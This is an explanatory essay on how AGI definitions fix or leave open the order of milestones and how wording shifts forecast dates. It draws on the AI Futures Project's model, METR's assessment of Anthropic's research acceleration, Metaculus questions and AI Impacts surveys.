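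OpenAI has since worked on this weakness. It says Astra can keep notes through a long programming job and search its earlier work, though this feature was still experimental at launch. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through notes or through changes to the model itself is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts as people would expect. He is right that a definition based on performance should not depend on the mechanism. But a new employee who keeps excellent notes may still not get better at the job, and a 40-minute computer task is too short to show whether Astra would.

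## How definitions set the order of milestones

GPT-6 Astra meets the easiest definitions of AGI but not some harder ones, so AGI may arrive on a different date for each definition. If every system that meets definition B also meets definition A, then A cannot be first met later than B. The first system to meet B also meets A, and an earlier system may already have met A.

The rule also constrains probabilities. A forecaster has to give A at least as high a chance as B of arriving by any particular year, so the median for A cannot be later than the median for B. Anyone who publishes medians in the opposite order has made a mistake, regardless of how AI develops. The rule does not set the size of the gap, and both milestones could arrive on the same day.

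The order of two milestones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows from their definitions. A TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An ASI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. Any ASI is therefore also a TED-AI, so ASI cannot come first.

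AGI defined by work and AGI defined by cognitive ability have no such relation, so either could come first. A system that forgets everything overnight might still do most of the paid work in an economy, if most of that work came in short pieces. It could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter while scoring zero for memory storage on the ten-domain test from Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with full marks on that test might be unable to do physical work, and it would not meet the charter's definition if physical jobs earned more than half of all wages.

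The definitions also leave open whether superintelligence in thought or the full automation of physical labour comes first. A superintelligence could exist in a data centre with no means of doing physical work, and a large enough collection of narrow robots could harvest, weld and clean even if none of them could follow a conversation. People who expect superintelligence first may reply that it would design the robots. They could well be right, but that depends on engineering and factories.

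One milestone may seem to imply another when the implication depends on an unstated condition, such as cost. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A TED-AI codes as well as anyone alive, but it would meet this definition only if it were cheap enough to run. If it cost $10,000 an hour, the company would keep its engineers, and TED-AI would have arrived before the automated coder.

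### Two systems and three milestones

Suppose laboratories build two systems and score them against skilled adults in four domains. For simplicity, each domain accounts for a quarter of all wages.

| | Jagged system | Flat system |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better than every human | 60th percentile |
| Coding | 99th percentile | 60th percentile |
| Writing | 90th percentile | 60th percentile |
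| Long-term memory | 5th percentile | 60th percentile |
| **Above the median in most work** | Passes (75% of wages) | Passes (100% of wages) |
| **Above the median in every domain** | Fails | Passes |
| **Superhuman in mathematics** | Passes | Fails |

If the jagged system appears in 2028 and the flat one in 2031, superhuman mathematics comes three years before human-level ability in every domain. If the flat system appears first, the order is reversed. The only fixed order here is that the "most work" milestone cannot come after the "every domain" milestone, because a system above the median in every domain must also be above it in most work.

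Researchers call this kind of unevenness jaggedness, and it can shorten the gap between two milestones. If engineers kept improving the jagged system until its memory reached the 50th percentile, it would be at least at human level in every domain for the first time, but already far beyond that level in mathematics. It might need only a better memory and slightly better writing to match the top experts in every domain. A forecaster who defined AGI as "the median in every domain" would then see a very short wait between AGI and TED-AI, even if progress had not sped up.

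Real systems have uneven abilities even within programming. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with the tasks METR uses, the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The same system's horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of programming.

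### OpenAI's levels and research targets

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels for tracking progress towards AGI.

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2: Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3: Agents | Take actions on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5: Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

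The levels are numbered as if each builds on the one below, but their descriptions mostly do not require this. A program can prove theorems without being able to chat, so level 2 does not imply level 1. A ship's autopilot acts for days but cannot solve a school algebra problem, so level 3 does not imply level 2. AlphaFold was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed, so on a literal reading level 4 arrived before level 1 was widely known. A payroll bureau is an organisation but does not invent anything, so level 5 does not imply level 4. Level 5 does seem to imply level 3, because doing an organisation's work requires taking actions.

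OpenAI could reply that its levels describe one general system that keeps its earlier abilities as it gains new ones. This would make the order true by definition, but it would also change what the upper levels mean. "Innovators", defined as AI that aids invention, would also have to converse, reason and act, so its date would depend on whichever of the four abilities came last.

OpenAI's later targets are narrower. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

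A system that can run a research programme can presumably also do a few days' work within one, so the definitions of these two targets nearly settle their order. But the choice of research as the target is a bet, and it departs from OpenAI's 2024 scale, which put general problem-solving and action before invention. An AI could meet the newer targets by taking over AI research while still being bad at other work, such as selling insurance.

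### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project makes the same bet and states it more fully. It became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence within a year. The scenario was one possible path. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, 2027 was only their most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later.

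The project's forecasting model uses five milestones:

- An automated coder (AC) can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all of the company's AI research, including deciding what to try. Its judgement about research matches that of the best human researcher.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is further above the company's best human researcher than that person is above the median one, with a gap twice as large.
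- TED-AI matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- ASI exceeds them, by the margin given earlier.

The ordering rule sorts the steps between them as follows, if running costs do not get in the way.

| Claim | True by definition? |
|---|---|
| AC comes no later than SAR | Yes, because AI research includes coding |
| SAR comes no later than SIAR | Yes |
| SAR comes no later than TED-AI | Almost. AI research is a cognitive task, but "virtually all" allows a few exceptions |
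| SIAR comes before TED-AI | No. A system could match the best experts in every field without far exceeding them in AI research |
| TED-AI comes no later than ASI | Yes |
| AC or SAR comes before AI can do most other work | No |
| The steps after SAR follow quickly | No |

Even the first row depends on the wording. The more recent *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A company might prefer AI researchers with brilliant ideas even if they were still worse than its engineers at some coding. SAR would then arrive before AC, although the project surely doesn't intend this.

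The last two rows affect the dates most. If AI can do AI research before it can do most other work, it can speed up its own development, and the later milestones may come in quick succession. If AI research is among the last kinds of work AI can do, most of the economy could be automatable before this speedup starts.

### How the model turns measurements into dates

The original version of the model starts with METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50 percent chance of success. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 70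 minutes.

The forecasters then choose the horizon that would correspond to an automated coder. They convert it into "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. The model simulates how soon a leading company would reach that amount, given forecasts of its chips, its staff and how much its own AI systems speed up the research. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

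Choosing the horizon is largely guesswork. Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years, or 1,200 months, takes about ten doublings (log₂ 1,200 ≈ 10.2), which adds almost three and a half years at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months. The assumed shape of the trend affects the date even more. In December 2025, changing from a curve that steepens over time to a plain exponential, with all other settings fixed, delayed Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

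The measurements also have problems. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and longer tasks are expensive to build and time. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit in spring 2026. Kokotajlo also suspects that METR used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, so task lengths may not be comparable across the scale. The way METR fits the curve can even give a system a shorter horizon when it gets better at some tasks.

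For these reasons, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put more weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift in August 2026 was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The calculation is short:

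(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

This calculation puts the automated coder at around May 2028. But Kokotajlo, based on a METR study, considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. With that value, the same calculation gives a wait of about 44 months, which moves the date to 2030.

The five-month doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The first figure was the median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing different groups and averages. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Kokotajlo chose a slower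 rate than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to other researchers' judgement.

After the automated coder milestone, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but taste determines how much it learns from each one. The time from that milestone to SAR depends on how good the AI's taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when chips for experiments are scarce.

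Once AI does all the research, the important number is the ratio of each doubling time for research speed to the one before it. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at a ratio of 0.7 and almost four years at a ratio of 1.2. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the ratio in the middle case was 1.2 when better research taste was the only source of progress, and doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. Growth in computing power can shorten the doubling times whether the ratio is above or below 1.

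The model estimates dates for the last milestones, TED-AI and ASI, by converting skill at AI research into general ability. This conversion is the least developed part of the model, and the project describes it as "very rough".

### The latest dates

In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029, and by April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

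On 10 November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors announced a much larger change. All of them now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, with medians in that year or earlier. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, so some of their medians presumably fall before then and others after. For ASI, one of their methods, Davidson's toy model, gives a date about a year away if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

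All of these dates are estimates of how fast companies could develop AI if nobody deliberately slows them down by much. Several heads of AI companies have called for a slower pace.

The change followed a METR report on Anthropic, which the next part of this section describes. From that report, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then used several methods to date SAR:

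| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

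The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods seem to rely mostly on data from one company, much of it staff estimates or figures that outsiders cannot check. The last method has a further weakness because it keeps only the simulations that match what happened, which corrects the model's settings but not its structure. When a model gives a probability of less than 4 percent to what then happens, either or both may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues list possible explanations for the error, call the analysis highly preliminary, and say that they reached no strong conclusions.

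AI 2027's record gives some reason for caution about judging its scenario either too fast or too slow. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later raised to about 75 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this average included data centres and benchmark scores, while the speed-up from AI, which matters more for the argument, was only 17 percent of what had been predicted. By November, Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew very quickly during 2026, or nobody can yet measure it well enough to tell whether the scenario is on schedule, or both.

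### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. By its count, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The percentage also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise, but the index doesn't measure whether the company is making progress faster.

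METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the pace of Anthropic's research close to a sustained doubling, which Anthropic itself had not found earlier. Over 11 weeks, four METR researchers examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

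The central measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding that to the baseline of 1 gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

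Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gives for why its figure might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The first reason matters more for the coding-first bet. If Redwood Research is right that AI does far better on easily checked tasks, the index will rise faster than AI's ability to do research.

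Outsiders have little evidence to check this against, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defends the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. That is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

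It is still unclear whether the pace has undergone a sustained doubling, because the best estimate is just under two, the plausible range extends well to either side, and the record covers one year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

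The speed-up also came before full automation. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. The feedback at Anthropic seems to have begun before either automated coding or automated research, though a sequence that lists these as milestones can give the impression that it begins at one of them.

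### The case for coding first, and the case against

The main reason to expect AI to automate coding early is that computers can check code. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so developers can train a model on a huge number of attempts without paying a person to judge each one. No such test exists for a marketing strategy or a custody agreement. Coding also happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it because they are among the biggest employers of programmers. Redwood Research's finding fits this explanation, since AI's lead is greatest on the tasks that are easiest to check.

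AI research may be within reach for similar reasons, because many experiments end in a number that shows whether an idea worked. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, again on tasks with checkable answers. Kokotajlo argues that AI could automate nearly all AI research before it learns on the job as people do, since companies could make up for the lack of such learning with huge working memories, frequent retraining and data from all the copies they run. On this view, the jagged system in the earlier example could start improving its successors before its memory was fixed.

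The model treats coding as the first stage and taste as the second. If the P-Zero result holds up, however, AI reached expert taste on some tasks while companies still employed many programmers. An automated coder still cannot come later than a SAR that does all of a company's research, but the two might arrive together. The model's forecast of a separate stage in between would then be wrong, even though the order was right.

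Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding might not bring automated research much closer. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and the code is useless without that work, then even instant coding can only double their output. He stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree. His argument might help explain a gap between two figures from Anthropic. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company was improving its models only about twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the employees may simply be wrong. But even if they were right about the tasks they had in mind, the rest of their work could limit the company's progress.

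A more serious objection is that the last part of a programmer's job to be automated may depend on abilities that other jobs also require. Halstead suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could be what holds back the automated coder, which roughly means whether the AI judges evidence well and does what people want. A programmer has to notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing, or admit that a test passed for a bad reason. Lawyers, managers and accountants need the same abilities. If those abilities come last, AI might do 95 percent of coding years before it does 95 percent of legal work, yet finish both at about the same time. The automated coder, which has to replace the whole coding staff, would then arrive only shortly before TED-AI.

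There is good evidence that AI can do more of the work in coding than in most other occupations. The evidence that AI will take over all of coding and AI research first is weaker, because the best measurements come from tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) is much shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes seriously the possibility of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 but puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent.

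Forecasters also disagree about how long TED-AI would take to follow the automated coder. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. This makes sense if coding is ahead because it is easy to check, since a superhuman AI researcher would still have to find a way to train for work that nobody can check easily.

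## How definitions move the forecast dates

Published median dates for human-level AI run from 2028 to beyond 2100. Some of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the rest comes from differences in the questions. Forecasters were asked about very different targets, and in one well-known survey, rewording the question without changing its meaning seems to have moved the answer by decades.

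Several dates in the table below come from surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces a later survey. That survey's dates appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, which reports that the researchers answered in December 2024 but the results were not published until September 2026.

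The table also includes an older poll from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two dates are medians from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, as of July 2026.

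| Who answered, and when | Target | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI: machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour: unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
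| AI researchers, 2024 | HLMI, as in 2023 | 2042 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
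| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes tests of conversation, reading, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a harder conversation test, two written tests and a robotics task | October 2032 |

The oldest poll and the 2024 survey give similar dates for HLMI, 2040 and 2042, but the 2024 survey defines it as a much harder achievement. The older definition requires a machine only to match a typical human in most professions, and it ignores cost. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in two ways in one document because each definition matches one of these surveys.

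Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because they expected "human-level" and "AGI" to put some experts off. One expert still wrote back unable to say what a "typical human" is. In hindsight, they thought they should have specified whether "most professions" in their definition meant most of the professions on a list or the ones that most working people have. A machine could meet the definition under one reading and not the other.

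### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a system that meets a list of conditions. A single system has to meet all of them, and it must be unified enough to do things like explain its own answers, so a bundle of separate programs would not count. For "weakly general" AI, the system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people in typed conversation;
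- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that people interpret easily but that grammar alone does not settle;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

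None of these looks very hard for the AI of 2026, but the limit on training data is awkward. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams, so under a strict reading of the limit it could get every question right and still fail. The August 2028 date is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will build and test a system under these conditions, or whether Metaculus will interpret them generously.

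To count as "general" AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and has judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also average 90 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in each subject. On APPS, a programming test, it must solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems at the first attempt.

The remaining condition is that the system can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot arms and instructions written for people. This is much more than the purely mental definitions of AGI require, though OpenAI's charter might require much more still. One successful demonstration is enough, and a machine that can assemble a model car may not be able to work as a nurse or a plumber. The robotics task probably accounts for some of the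 four years between the two medians, but the harder Turing test must account for some too.

A system can count as "general" without counting as "weakly general", because the "general" definition does not require it to take the SAT or play Montezuma's Revenge. The ordering rule from the previous section therefore does not apply, and the harder question could resolve first.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for versions with a robotics condition. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. If those figures are for the harder question, its date has since moved about a year later.

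Neither question has a condition about jobs, prices or sales. Someone could expect Metaculus's general AI in 2032 and the expert panel's AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

### The expert panel's conditional date

The panel's definition is unusually complete. It sets the level of the human competitor (the 90th percentile of professionals), fixes that person's performance as of 2025, and limits the system's running cost. It is also strict because it covers "every" mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, engineers and accountants would still fail if it fell short in psychotherapy. A footnote to the same post describes a different target, outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires a higher level of performance, but not on every task.

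The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability must be 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The experts put it at 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, and 62.5 percent is halfway between those values, so an even chance comes in about 2057 or 2058. A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' date for AGI makes them sound about seven years more optimistic than they are, though this figure is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

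The question also asks whether most of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it does. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented a similar forecast as a plain probability. In the corrected version, the average expert predicts that 23 percent of panelists will say in 2030 that AI most closely matches a scenario of rapid progress. This forecast of panelists' opinions is different from a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

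### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap in the table is between two answers from the same survey. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable" |
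| Meaning of "fully automatable" | Not used | "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Work that favours a human by its nature, such as jury service | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Capability or use | "Think feasibility, not adoption." | "Think feasibility, not adoption." |
| Assumption | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None stated |
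| Questions just before | No similar questions | Dates for four named occupations, then for one that the respondent expects to be among the last |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. This rules out the most natural explanation of the 69-year gap, which is that firms will take that long to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues suggest this explanation when they write that full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". However, a researcher who thought that machines would be able to do everything by 2047, and that employers would take until 2116 to install them, should have given 2047 as the answer to both questions.

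The two dates are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, because an occupation consists of tasks. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI. It might come earlier, since the survey's explanation of full automation requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, and each occupation could have a different machine.

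"Every task" should cover everything a surgeon does at work, including deciding when not to operate, taking responsibility and talking to the family. Someone might still see these as parts of the occupation that go beyond its tasks, and respondents may have read the phrase that narrowly. The survey also asked about 39 separate tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay, and anyone with those in mind could easily think that "every task" was a smaller achievement than replacing every surgeon.

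The gap is not peculiar to 2023. The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio, and the rest from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. They mention that only the HLMI question assumed no disruption to science. Respondents to the labour question could have allowed for a war or some other disaster that stops research. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives figures for the original analysis that allow a rough check. The chance of full automation reaches 20 percent in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50 percent if nothing disrupts science. Disaster could explain the whole gap only if respondents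 put the chance of one by 2051 at 60 percent or more, because a figure above 50 percent must be multiplied by 0.4 or less to give 20 percent. Few researchers can have been that pessimistic, so the missing assumption is at most a small part of the explanation.

The questions asked beforehand seem a more likely cause. By the time respondents gave a date for all occupations, they had already dated surgeons and shop assistants and thought of an occupation that would take longer than most to automate. The HLMI question didn't prompt them to think of hard cases. Psychologists call it a framing effect when equivalent questions get different answers, and this looks like a large one. Asking a random half of respondents about all occupations without the earlier questions would show how much of the gap those questions cause.

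Grace and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so the inconsistency may lie between groups of similar people rather than within any one person's answers. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to cite "what AI researchers expect", because the same population seems to hold both views, depending on how the question is asked.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

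A second framing effect changes the date without changing the target. The survey asked half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having arrived. It gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability that the milestone would arrive within each. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any processing.

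| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for a year typically gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically gave it 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. After processing the answers, Grace and colleagues find a 50 percent chance within 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

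How researchers process the survey answers also affects the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average everyone's probabilities for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. A group of firm sceptics can keep that average low even for distant years. The average probability of full automation of labour does not reach 80 percent until 2843, even though most respondents' curves show it as nearly certain by 2500.

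Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and combines them with equal weight. Using medians instead of averages, he gets a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He combines the framings partly because people given two dates tend to choose one. Of seven academic works he found that cited either 2023 result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the labour date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) admitted to "biasedly" leaving the labour question out of her headline date.

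Combining the answers makes it harder to pick the convenient one, but it does not reconcile them, and neither group gave 2073 as its estimate. If the question about occupations made people think of hard cases, or the question about tasks made them forget such cases, one of the two dates is a worse measure of what researchers think, and averaging it in does not help. Adamczewski's other recommendation, to publish a range instead of a single year, is easier to accept.

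### Disagreement under a fixed definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. The raw survey answers support this conclusion. When respondents all read the same HLMI definition and estimated the chance of reaching it within 20 years, the middle 70 percent of answers ranged from 4 to 75 percent. In three successive surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

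A smaller, more recent poll shows the same thing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of these researchers, 22.3 percent thought it already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. "A wide range" is open to interpretation, so a few of them may have been disagreeing about what the words mean. But no definition of AGI will settle whether it needs a fundamental breakthrough, as 52.4 percent thought, or whether current methods are enough, as 19.4 percent thought.

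The AI Futures Project's forecasters think that TED-AI, which has to match the very best experts, could well arrive before 2028. The panel's forecast for AGI is more than twenty years later, although its AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile. The panel also sets a cost limit and requires a product on sale, but those conditions can hardly explain so large a gap. The few months between the two forecasts can hardly explain it either, although METR's report on Anthropic came out in between and might have changed some panelists' forecasts.

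Forecast dates also depend on who is surveyed. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and had a 10 percent response rate. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. Those researchers have seen unreleased models but have a financial interest in AI, so leaving them out could make the forecast date either less or more accurate.

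Forecasts from formal models vary even more than those based on judgement. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the median date was 2052 for a model based on the computing power of brains and after 3000 for one based on the rate of new insights. The review's judgement-based forecasts, which used no explicit model or only partly relied on one, fell between 2039 and 2060.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

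Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2047, but on shorter-term questions about AI, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reviews forecasting contests on AI benchmarks. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They did so again in the contest for 2023, and AI experts were further off than the other forecasters. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 2 percent to 25 percent within months of its release in November 2024.

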